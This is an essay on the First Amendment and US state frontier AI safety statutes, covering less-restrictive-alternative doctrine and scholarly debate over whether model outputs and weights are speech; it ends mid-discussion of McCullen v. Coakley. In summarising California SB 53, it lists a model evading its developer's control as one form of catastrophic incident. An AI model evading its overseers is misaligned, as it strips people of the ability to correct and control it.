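# Less Restrictive Alternatives and the Constitutionality of Frontier AI Safety Laws

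## The test and the AI laws it could reach

In United States constitutional law, a less restrictive alternative is a measure that would serve the government's goal while burdening speech less than the challenged law. When a law burdens speech protected by the First Amendment, a court may ask why the legislature did not choose such an alternative. If the government cannot show that the alternative would fail, the court may strike the law down. Several states now regulate the developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level, and courts may have to decide whether this test applies to those laws.

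Suppose a state forbids developers to release any model that gives usable help with a mass-casualty weapon. A developer sues. It accepts that the state may try to prevent such attacks, but argues that prosecuting people who try to build the weapon would be a less restrictive way to do so than banning the model's release. The argument's chance of success depends on how closely the court examines the law.

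The test a court applies depends on whether and how a law burdens speech. A content-based law, such as a ban on criticising the mayor, applies because of what speech says. Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling interest and pursue it by the least restrictive effective means. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume at night, applies for reasons unrelated to the message. If it burdens speech, it faces intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important interest and must not burden speech substantially more than necessary. Laws that burden no speech, including most product safety laws, face only rational-basis review, which requires them to be reasonably related to a legitimate goal. Lawyers call the fit between a law's burdens and its goal "tailoring".

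The developer's reply that the state could prosecute users instead has more force under stricter scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, as the Supreme Court applied it in United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group (2000) and Ashcroft v. ACLU (2004), the state must prove that prosecuting users would be less effective than its law. Intermediate scrutiny is less demanding, but a court may still ask whether the state seriously tried the tools it already had, as the Court did in McCullen v. Coakley (2014). Under rational-basis review, the reply is a policy argument for the legislature.

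The hypothetical ban is also hard to classify. "Usable help with a weapon" describes something a model might say, so the ban sounds content-based. The state would answer that it is regulating what the model can do, much as it regulates a toxin, and not what the model says. Much of the scholarly dispute is over which description fits.

### What the statutes require

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety statute for frontier developers, and none contains such a ban. The statutes impose milder safety mandates (binding duties meant to prevent severe harm). Developers must publish a safety policy and follow it, report incidents and, in Illinois, hire an outside auditor.

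Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert, describes it as the first legislation of its kind in the country. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a public archive of AI legislation, contains definitions that New York and Illinois later adopted almost word for word. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property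 damage. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The weapons item is the only one that concerns what a model tells somebody rather than what it does. The definition also excludes information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This should help a state defend the law's tailoring, because suppressing information that is already available would prevent very little harm.

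SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs). All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report covers basic matters such as intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may redact published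 documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 compels disclosure and also penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework. If the framework promises to withhold models above some capability threshold, the developer must keep that promise until it changes the framework. It can do so as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state therefore requires the developer to have a policy and follow it, but lets the developer decide most of what the policy says. The AGORA text also includes a finding that the major developers already publish such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. This finding is a first step towards the record, meaning the evidence a government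 would put before a court, on why voluntary action falls short.

New York began with a bill much closer to the imaginary ban. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed with the legislature to amend it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

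The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on risky releases and follows California's law closely. It differs in its deadline for incident reports (72 hours) and in its penalties, which rise to $3 million for repeat violations. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement looks more like business registration than a licence, because the statement as the Act describes it covers names, addresses, ownership and contacts, and the Act does not make filing depend on any finding that the model is safe.

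Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The legislative tracker LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the Act's framework and transparency duties, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit does not certify that a model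 is safe, and the Act does not make release depend on a favourable result.

Apart from the first version of New York's bill, California's Senate Bill 1047 came closest to the imaginary ban. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. According to its digest, the bill would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". To comply, a developer might have had to keep a finished model off the market; publishing a document would not have been enough.

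Under the dates set in the statutes, only California's act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is in force in December 2026. The New York and Illinois acts take effect on January 1, 2027, but the Illinois act's framework and audit duties do not begin until January 1, 2028.

### Whether these laws burden protected speech

A developer can demand a less restrictive alternative only if the law burdens protected speech. A federal court in Florida addressed early on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge refused, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model). The case later settled, so the ruling remains one trial judge's decision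 at an early stage of a lawsuit. Most of the detailed argument on the question is in the scholarship.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes the fullest case against protection in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. He starts from the premise that protected speech requires a communication from somebody who holds First Amendment rights, and he argues that AI outputs don't meet this requirement. The AI system has no constitutional rights. The developer builds a system that can say almost anything, including things the developer has never thought about or would reject, and can neither write nor read the code that produces the answer. The user asks a question to get something other than their own thoughts back. A corporation's speech rights derive from those of the humans in it, so if no human is speaking, the corporation has no speech rights in the output. Salib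 compares the developer to a parent, whose child's remarks are not the parent's speech.

Salib says he is arguing against an emerging consensus. Other scholars have treated outputs as the speech of the programmers, the users and even, potentially, the AI systems. Salib still thinks outputs get some First Amendment protection, because people have an interest in hearing speech from speakers who lack rights and because they use AI as a tool to produce their own speech. He places outputs in these less protected categories, where courts apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker.

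Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein then applied this reasoning to an early draft of SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The draft asked developers to certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities or else take precautions against their use, which would have kept some developers from publishing open weights (model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify). They argue that weights almost never express anything, because no human writes them or can read them, and that a state restricting weights is therefore regulating what they do. They consider weights and outputs to be tools for expression at most, and conclude that a rule against mass-casualty capabilities would survive intermediate scrutiny.

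Their fallback argument is that even if weights or outputs have some expressive element, courts already apply intermediate scrutiny to things that are both functional and expressive, such as source code for evading copyright protection. The Supreme Court has also long allowed restrictions on some dangerous speech, including speech integral to a crime. They accept that their reading could keep some models off the market indefinitely, and compare this to a burn ban in a dry year, which doesn't violate the First Amendment even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They also recognise that a law against AI criticism of the government would fail, and that a regulator's practice of rejecting every safety certification unread might fail too.

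Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues in *AI + 1A* (2026) that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. He cites Lamont v. Postmaster General (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. He also cites Smith v. California (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would stock fewer books and his customers would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold argues that a government that bans AI outputs or imposes vague duties on AI companies likewise restricts what the public can read. He also argues that AI companies exercise editorial control. The Court treated content moderation as expressive in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), and he sees the same kind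 of choice in selecting training data, setting alignment objectives and designing guardrails.

Lamont is a difficult case for Salib because the reader won even though the publisher was abroad and the law only required the reader to return a postcard. But Salib accepts that readers have an interest in speech from speakers without rights, so the disagreement is about how strong that interest is. The postal law also singled out political propaganda, which a ban on help with nerve agents does not. Barthold also warns that without full protection the government could dictate what AI systems say about history or politics. That objection is much stronger against a rule of no protection than against Salib's position, which still gives courts a basis for striking down political censorship. Most of Barthold's examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on AI expert advice, and catastrophic misuse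 is a harder case for him.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024) that a model's weights contain the protected speech. He distinguishes a system's algorithms, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. A language model's weights encode a body of human speech, and people chose what went into it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would produce different results from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis relies on the statement in NetChoice that expressive activity includes presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech, and he asks at what point encoding such a compilation as weights would strip it of protection.

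Paradis answers the objection that nobody can read weights by pointing out that nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. The analogy is limited because a language model produces sentences that nobody wrote, whereas a CD plays back a recording. Paradis also concedes that models abstract their source material far more than ordinary compression does. His argument from curation seems stronger, since it does not need the weights to be legible. But a developer does not hand readers the compilation, and NetChoice did not decide whether something derived from a compilation gets the same treatment.

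### What each view implies for each duty

These writers mostly discuss releases and outputs, so the entries below on audits and reports are inferences from their premises, as are some of the finer distinctions about release.

| Duty | Salib | Lawfare authors | Barthold | Paradis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on dangerous outputs | Intermediate or weaker | Intermediate or weaker | Strict | Probably intermediate, if aimed at instructions for crimes |
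| Bar on unsafe release (SB 1047) | Intermediate or weaker | Intermediate or weaker | Strict, if it turns on what the model would say | Strict for language-model weights |
| Independent audit (SB 315) | Intermediate at most; perhaps rational basis | Intermediate at most; perhaps rational basis | Strict, if it pressures choices about guardrails; otherwise unclear | Strict, if he counts it as regulating model development |
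| Frameworks and incident reports (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | Compelled-disclosure rules | Compelled-disclosure rules | Compelled-disclosure rules; strict if the duty steers outputs | Compelled-disclosure rules; strict if he counts it as regulating model development |

The last row does not depend much on who is right about outputs. A company's employees write its safety framework, so a state that orders the company to publish it is compelling human speech. Publication duties are among the mildest in these statutes, but they raise the most familiar kind of speech claim, which a developer could bring even if Salib is right about everything else. Courts sometimes apply a less demanding test to compelled factual statements in commerce. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has gone to court over disclosure duties.

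For the other rows, the two writers who favour strict scrutiny would push a legislature in opposite directions. Paradis objects most to laws that target the size, development or dissemination of language models, and all three statutes apply above a threshold of training compute. He is fairly relaxed about laws that stop AI systems from generating instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder. Barthold's objection is strongest against those laws, because they restrict what a system may say. A law that uses a compute threshold instead of judging outputs therefore answers part of Barthold's objection but is open to Paradis's. Paradis adds that laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny in the national security context, so even on his view a state could try to prove that nothing less restrictive would work.

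## What the government must prove under strict scrutiny

In Playboy (2000) and Ashcroft (2004), the Supreme Court ruled against the government by five votes to four. Both cases concerned laws that Congress had passed to keep pornography away from children. The majorities accepted that the government could act against this problem, but found that it had not shown that a milder measure would be less effective than its law.

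### Playboy and the daytime ban

In the 1990s, cable companies scrambled adult channels so that only households that paid for them could watch. The scrambling was often imperfect, and bits of picture or sound, known as signal bleed, reached other homes. Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required operators to scramble these channels completely or show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Better scrambling was too expensive for many operators, so most chose the night hours. For two-thirds of the day, even households in their areas that wanted to watch the channels could not.

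Section 504 of the same Act let any subscriber ask the operator to fully block any channel for free. Playboy argued that this was a less restrictive alternative, because it removed a channel only from homes that didn't want it. The government had seemingly good evidence that this alternative didn't work. Between March 1996 and May 1997, while a court order kept the government from enforcing section 505, section 504 was the only blocking rule in effect, and fewer than 0.5% of cable subscribers asked for a block.

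Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion, which FindLaw reproduces along with the dissents, concedes that the public greeted section 504 with "a collective yawn". But the trial court had seen three possible explanations for the yawn:

- blocking on request did not work well, for technical or other reasons;
- blocking could have worked, but too few subscribers had heard about it;
- signal bleed bothered so few households that hardly anyone had a reason to ask.

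Section 505 could survive only if the government showed that blocking on request did not work. If subscribers hadn't heard that they could request blocking, Congress could make operators advertise it. If signal bleed bothered hardly anyone, there was little need for a daytime ban. The trial court found the evidence equally consistent with ineffective blocking and with a minor problem, and it could not tell whether subscribers had received enough notice. Justice Kennedy called this at best a draw, which meant the government lost because "the tie goes to free expression".

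The government's evidence on the size of the problem was thin. It offered a handful of complaints from the 16 years since Playboy began broadcasting. An expert estimated that signal bleed could reach 39 million homes with 29.5 million children, but nobody had surveyed how many homes it did reach. Congress had added section 505 in a floor amendment, without a committee hearing.

The government also objected that the trial court was comparing section 505 with a hypothetical alternative, section 504 plus a publicity campaign with inserts in cable bills and on-air notices. No one had tried that combination. Kennedy answered that the government had to prove the publicity would fail, and that the trial court did not have to predict how well it would work. This burden is heavy because an untried measure has no record of failure for the government to cite.

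Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that the government carried the burden of proof but thought it had met it. In a survey by Playboy itself, 75% of cable operators said that their systems were not completely free of bleed. And if bleed were trivial, he asked, why had so many operators given up sixteen hours of programming a day to avoid it? (Kennedy's answer was that a cautious operator facing penalties might do so even over flickers lasting a few seconds.)

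Breyer also doubted that better notice would help much. A parent had to know about the right to a block, discover what the child was watching, reach the cable company, wait for an installation, and perhaps start again if the block failed. Better notice would help with the first step but do little or nothing for the rest.

Justice Breyer's best argument in dissent was about cost. The trial record indicated that if more than 6% of subscribers asked for blocks, the expense would force Playboy off the air. Section 504 would therefore either protect few children, because few people used it, or restrict Playboy more than the daytime ban did. Kennedy replied that nothing in the record suggested so many households would ask, and that Playboy was willing to bear the cost. He admitted that Playboy's willingness might only mean it expected the scheme to fail, but the government again bore the burden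 of proof, and he would not assume this without evidence.

### Ashcroft and the internet filter

The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998 made it a crime to post material "harmful to minors" on the Web for commercial purposes, with penalties of up to $50,000 and six months in prison. A site had a defence if it checked visitors' ages, for example by requiring a credit card. The American Civil Liberties Union and a group of web publishers sued, arguing that Congress should promote filtering software for parents instead. A trial judge suspended the law in 1999. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court decided whether the suspension should last until a full trial.

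Kennedy, again writing for the majority, accepted that filters miss some pornography and block some innocent pages. But the government had to show that filters were less effective than COPA, not merely that they had flaws. The challengers did not have to show that filters were better. The trial judge had received no evidence on how often filters made either kind of mistake, so the government could not make the comparison.

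What evidence there was favoured filters. One witness had estimated that 40% of the material came from abroad, where COPA did not reach, while a filter can block a page from any country. American sites could also move overseas to escape the law. COPA itself had set up a commission to compare ways of protecting children online, and the commission had scored them for effectiveness:

| Measure | Commission's score |
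|---|---|
| Filters run by an internet provider | 7.4 |
| Filters on a home computer | 6.5 |
| Independent adult-ID checks | 5.9 |
| Credit card checks | 5.5 |

The home filter scored only 0.6 points higher than the adult-ID check, and a commission's scores are weaker evidence than a test of the software. But the government could hardly dismiss the scores, because Congress had asked for the comparison and the result favored filters over the age checks COPA relied on.

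Kennedy also worried that the record might be out of date. The trial judge had made his findings in February 1999, more than five years earlier. Since then, the number of internet hosts had grown from 36.7 million to 233.1 million, filters had probably improved, and Congress had passed two more laws that might count as alternatives, one banning misleading domain names and the other creating a child-safe "Dot Kids" domain. The majority therefore sent the case back for a trial with newer evidence. It left open the possibility that COPA could survive strict scrutiny, as a few laws in other fields have.

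This problem would be worse for a frontier AI law, because the legislature's evidence may describe models several generations old by the time of trial. Under Ashcroft, the government can bring newer evidence, but so can the developer, and a safeguard that barely worked when the legislature voted may work well by trial.

### Whether filters were already the status quo

Breyer dissented again, this time joined by two other justices. He mainly objected to treating filtering software as an alternative to COPA. Filters were already on sale when Congress passed the law, and children were still seeing pornography. In his view, relying on filters alone therefore meant doing nothing, which is always less restrictive than acting. He would have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks, and asked whether the age checks added enough to justify their burden on adults.

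He thought COPA clearly helped on that comparison. Filters let some pornography through, blocked a good deal of harmless material and cost a family about $40. They also depended on parents who were willing and able to supervise their children, and at least 5 million children were home alone at some point each week. Foreign sites did not trouble him much because, even if all of them ignored COPA, the law would still affect the other 60% of the material.

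Writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, Kennedy answered that any restriction on speech could pass if courts started from the status quo and asked only whether a new restriction added something. He also denied that the alternative was the status quo. The alternative was filters with support from Congress, which could give schools and libraries strong incentives to use them, encourage companies to improve them and encourage parents to install them. Congress had not tried this.

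The first answer is a little unfair to Breyer, who would still have weighed the law's burdens and looked for real alternatives after asking what it added. The second sets no obvious limit on the alternatives a court may consider. Breyer pointed out that the government could give every family a free computer with a filter installed, hire federal employees to train parents and spend millions on better software. With enough money, some less restrictive measure will nearly always work, and he thought the Constitution could not require the government to disprove "magic solutions". The majority did not say how much public spending a challenger may assume when proposing an alternative.

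The majority's view is still the law. Under Ashcroft, a state defending an AI safety mandate must show that the mandate would work better than the existing laws against murder, terrorism and computer intrusion, enforced as well as the state could plausibly enforce them. Showing that the mandate covers what those laws miss isn't enough.

### The trial and the appeal

The new trial took place in late 2006, and the government lost again. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, the trial judge, Lowell Reed (2007), found that about half of sexually explicit websites were foreign and that filters generally blocked about 95% of sexually explicit material. A study of filters commissioned by the government also helped the challengers. Among sexually explicit pages that came up in popular searches, the best filter blocked 98.7%, and most of the others blocked at least 95%. Filters did worse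 on pages drawn at random from search engines' indexes, where the weakest blocked only 39.8% of the explicit pages, but Reed put more weight on the pages that people visit.

Reed also noted that nobody had shown how effective COPA itself would be, and he had reasons for doubt. The age checks were weak. Between 2000 and 2005 the government had brought fewer than 20 obscenity prosecutions that did not also involve child pornography or certain other crimes against minors, so he did not expect it to enforce COPA widely. The Justice Department had warned Congress in 1998 that enforcing COPA could draw prosecutors away from more important cases. A government therefore must present evidence about its own law as well as the alternative, and a weak enforcement history can count against it. A state that passed an AI safety statute but gave its attorney general no staff to enforce it would face the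 same argument.

Reed's comparison does not account for how many homes use filters. His 95% figure applies only to computers running one. If COPA had worked perfectly on every American site, it would have removed half of the material. To match that, filters that block 95% would have to run in about 53% of homes (0.50 divided by 0.95). Reed's conclusions do not rest on any such calculation. A presumption from Playboy, which Ashcroft repeated, fills this gap: courts should not assume that parents who have full information will fail to act. That presumption suits parents and their own children better than it suits a mass-casualty attack, whose victims may never have used the model.

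The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the decision on July 22, 2008 and upheld the findings about filters (Stanford CIS, 2008). The judges compared filters to a belt and COPA to suspenders. If the belt works at least as well, they wrote, the government "cannot prosecute people for not wearing suspenders" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *3rd Circuit Invalidates Child Online Protection Act*, 2008). The Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*), and the Court refused on January 21, 2009 (Media Coalition, *ACLU v. Mukasey*). By then, more than ten years after Congress passed COPA, the government had never enforced it. In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas age-check law for pornography sites, but it did not overrule Ashcroft.

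### What makes an alternative adequate

Together, these decisions mean that a law fails strict scrutiny if an alternative is available, less restrictive and at least as effective. The challenger has to propose a plausible alternative, and the government then has to prove that it fails at least one of those conditions.

An alternative can be available even if nobody has tried it, as the publicity campaign in Playboy shows. It can also depend on private people choosing to act, so long as the government can encourage them. But Congress wrote both statutes, and it can do many things that a state cannot. Neither decision settles whether California would have to rule out an alternative that only Congress could adopt, such as an export control.

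Whether an alternative is less restrictive depends on how it would affect speech in practice. The majority easily found filters less restrictive than COPA because they carry no criminal penalties and an adult can switch them off. Breyer objected that the majority had not first determined how much speech COPA restricted. He read the law as covering little beyond legally obscene material, and on his reading filters would avoid only a small burden. The 6% argument in Playboy raises a related difficulty, which is that a measure that seems mild may cost enough to silence a speaker. A state could make a similar argument against an alternative to an AI mandate, for instance that the threat of unlimited damages would keep more models off the market than an audit would. It would need evidence of the cost, which the government in Playboy did not have.

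The phrase "at least as effective" comes from Reno v. ACLU (1997), in which the Court struck down COPA's predecessor. Read literally, it means that the government wins if it proves the alternative is even slightly less effective. Breyer's looser test in Playboy would have asked whether the alternative was "similarly" effective and whether the law's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits. He meant this to give legislatures some leeway, but it could also hurt them, because a court that weighs proportion might reject a very burdensome law that works only slightly better than a mild one.

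### How the goal decides the comparison

A court has to define the goal of two measures before it can decide which is more effective. In Playboy, much of the disagreement between Kennedy and Breyer came from how they defined the goal rather than from the evidence on blocking. Kennedy treated the goal as helping parents who wanted the channels blocked, which blocking on request under section 504 does almost by definition. Breyer thought the goal was also to protect children whose parents did not know about the problem or weren't at home to deal with it. Blocking on request does nothing for those children until a parent acts, so in his view section 504 could not be an adequate alternative.

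The Court took the same approach in Ashcroft. Congress had said in COPA that the Web could frustrate "parental supervision or control", and Kennedy took this to mean that parents lacked the ability to supervise, which filters provide, and not the will. If Congress had written that many parents would never supervise their children online, filters would have looked like a much weaker alternative, but the government would then have had to defend overriding parents' choices. The government made a similar argument in Playboy, and Kennedy replied that even if such an interest existed, it was not compelling enough to justify so wide a restriction.

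A government can't avoid comparison with less restrictive alternatives by defining its goal narrowly. If a court applied strict scrutiny to the Illinois duty to hire an independent auditor, what the state had to prove would depend on the goal it claimed. If the goal is to prevent mass-casualty attacks, the state has to compare the audit with prosecution, liability and anything else that prevents attacks. If the goal is to find out whether developers keep their published safety promises, prosecuting attackers is not an alternative, and there are few others. But the state would then have to persuade the court that checking those promises is itself a compelling interest, which is harder than showing that preventing mass death is one. The best goal for the state is probably in between, such as detecting dangerous failures at a developer before anyone is hurt. It would also help if the legislature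 had written that goal into the statute.

The goal also affects how a court treats what a law leaves out. Filters can block email and chat, which COPA did not cover. The challengers counted this in the filters' favour, but Reed saw that this put the government in a difficult position, because Congress had limited COPA to the Web after the Court found the earlier law too broad. He accepted the government's narrower goal of protecting children from material on the Web, noted that a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time, and left email and chat out of his comparison of filters with COPA. Reed's reasoning would help a state whose AI law covers only models above a threshold of training compute. A developer will say that smaller models can be dangerous too. The state can answer that its goal is to address the risks from the largest models, provided its findings explain why it began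 with them.

### When the alternatives work together

Suppose a state forbids the release of frontier models that fail a safety test, and strict scrutiny applies. A developer proposes two less restrictive measures: tougher prosecution of people who attempt biological attacks, and subsidies for DNA suppliers that screen their customers' orders. The table gives invented figures for how many of every 100 attempted attacks each option would stop.

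| Measures in force | Attempts stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Release ban alone | 80 |
| Prosecution alone | 50 |
| DNA checks alone | 50 |
| Prosecution and DNA checks, if they stop the same attempts | 50 |
| Prosecution and DNA checks, if they work independently | 75 |
| Prosecution and DNA checks, if each stops what the other misses | 100 |

If the state may compare its ban with one measure at a time, it wins easily, 80 to 50, but the cases suggest that courts will not allow this. The winning alternative in Playboy combined blocking with publicity, and Kennedy added that Congress could fine operators who were slow to respond to blocking requests. Reed listed training for parents, incentives or mandates for internet providers, built-in filters in operating systems, subsidies for poorer families and further research. In both cases, though, the extra measures made a single tool work better.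 Neither court said that a challenger may add together separate programmes, such as a criminal law and a subsidy. But a legislature can pass both, so it would be odd for a court to refuse to consider them together, and the state should probably prepare to show that its ban beats the combination.

The state could still win. If the two measures work independently, DNA checks stop half of the 50 attempts that prosecution misses, for a total of 75. Under the majority's wording, stopping 75 is less effective than stopping 80. But the state would need evidence precise enough to tell 75 from 80, and it would need to know how far the two measures overlap. Without knowing the overlap, it could say only that the combination stops between 50 and 100 attempts. The state would then lose, because it has the burden of proving that the combination is less effective.

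Breyer's warning about magic solutions also applies here. If the developer adds a third measure that independently stops half of what remains, such as rewards for informants, the total rises to 87.5, which is more than the ban stops. A challenger who can keep adding measures can outperform almost any law on paper. The natural check is for courts to require that every measure in the package be plausible and available, and that the challenger describe each one well enough for the state to test it.

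If the package does stop 87.5 attempts, the state might reply that it wants the ban as well. If the ban worked independently of the other three measures, adding it would stop 10 of the 12.5 attempts that still get through. For Breyer, those 10 attempts would be the main argument for the law. Under the majority's rule they don't count, because the package alone already stops more attempts than the ban alone would.

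## What changes under intermediate scrutiny

Under intermediate scrutiny, a content-neutral law may not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government can usually satisfy this test more easily than the one in Playboy and Ashcroft, but less restrictive alternatives still matter, and the government lost in McCullen partly because of them.

### Draft cards and loud concerts

The usual test for laws that regulate conduct but incidentally restrict expression comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft registration card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to win others over to his antiwar beliefs. Congress had made it a crime to knowingly destroy such a card. Chief Justice Earl Warren upheld O'Brien's conviction and wrote that a law of this kind is valid if it meets four conditions:

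- the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
- it furthers an important or substantial interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it restricts speech no more than is essential to that interest.

Warren applied the last condition leniently, although its wording resembles a least-restrictive-means test. A regulation already required men to carry their cards at all times, and wilfully breaking it was a crime. The appeals court therefore concluded that the new law served no valid purpose. Warren saw nothing improper in Congress protecting the same interest twice. He also noted that the two rules covered different wrongs, since a man who destroyed somebody else's card would break only the new one. On this reasoning, a state's AI safety mandate would not be invalid merely because computer intrusion and weapons offences are already crimes.

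In Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989), the Court said outright that the government did not have to use the least restrictive means. New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician, partly because earlier concerts by Rock Against Racism had drawn noise complaints. An appeals court struck down the rule because the city had not shown that the rule was the least intrusive way to control the volume. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kennedy, who later wrote the opinions in Playboy and Ashcroft, wrote for the Court that a content-neutral rule fits its goal closely enough if the government would achieve the goal "less effectively" without it.

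This is close to the question Justice Breyer wanted to ask in Ashcroft. In the earlier release-ban example, adding the ban to the developer's package of milder measures would stop 10 further attacks. Those attacks count under Ward, although they did not count under strict scrutiny.

Kennedy kept one limit, that the government may not burden speech if a substantial part of the burden does nothing to advance its goal. His example was a ban on handbills, which would reduce litter but also suppress a great many handbills that never become litter. The bandshell rule silenced no one, and the city's technician followed the performers' wishes about the sound mix. Kennedy acknowledged that the group's objection would have had considerable force if the rule had substantially damaged the performers' sound quality.

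He justified the looser rule by pointing to the limited role of judges. Deciding how quiet a park should be, and how to keep it quiet, is a policy choice, and the Court had said in an earlier case that judges had neither the authority nor the competence to run the parks. A second reason, which the Supreme Court (2025) repeated in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, is that content-neutral laws usually pose less risk of driving particular ideas out of public debate. The second reason seems to matter more. Comparing internet filters with age checks also takes technical judgment, yet in Ashcroft the Court made the government prove its case because the law targeted content.

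Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in Ward with two other justices, thought the majority had replaced constitutional scrutiny with "mandatory deference". The city had a general noise ordinance that it chose not to enforce. The National Park Service managed the volume at its own events by measuring sound at the perimeter, talking to sponsors and, if necessary, cutting the power. Under the majority's test, Marshall wrote, these options would not matter even if the city's rule worked only slightly better. He also asked how a court could tell whether a law burdens substantially more speech than necessary if it may not examine alternatives. This is a good objection, because "necessary" implies a comparison, and McCullen partly answers it.

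### The buffer zones in McCullen

In 2007, Massachusetts made it a crime to stand on a public road or sidewalk within 35 feet of an entrance or driveway of an abortion clinic. The law exempted patients, clinic staff, police and people passing through. Eleanor McCullen and several others, who tried to talk quietly with women entering the clinics and offer them leaflets, sued the state. One of them estimated that she had about 100 successful conversations before the 35-foot zones existed and none afterward.

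The state had tried a weaker rule first. A 2000 law barred protesters within 18 feet of an entrance from coming within six feet of another person to talk or hand out leaflets without that person's consent. Police found this hard to enforce in a crowd. A Boston police captain told legislators that his officers had made about five arrests at the city's Planned Parenthood clinic, and that a fixed zone would "make our job so much easier".

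All nine justices agreed in the Supreme Court's *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) that the 35-foot zones were unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five of them, held that the law was content-neutral, because a person broke it by standing in the wrong place, whatever they said. He then found that it burdened substantially more speech than necessary, and listed milder tools that the state could use:

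- its existing ban on obstructing clinic entrances, which was part of the same statute;
- a law modelled on the federal Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act, which punishes force, threats and obstruction, and which about a dozen other states had copied;
- an ordinance like New York City's, which makes it a crime to follow and harass someone near a clinic;
- local traffic rules, for people who block driveways;
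- court orders against particular people who had broken the law;
- police orders telling a crowd at the door to disperse.

Massachusetts replied that it had tried other approaches and they had failed. But it could not name any prosecution under its existing laws in at least 17 years, and the most recent court orders it cited dated from the 1990s. Its evidence of crowding came mainly from one clinic in Boston on Saturday mornings. No other state had fixed zones of this kind, which made Roberts suspect that Massachusetts had passed over less restrictive options too readily.

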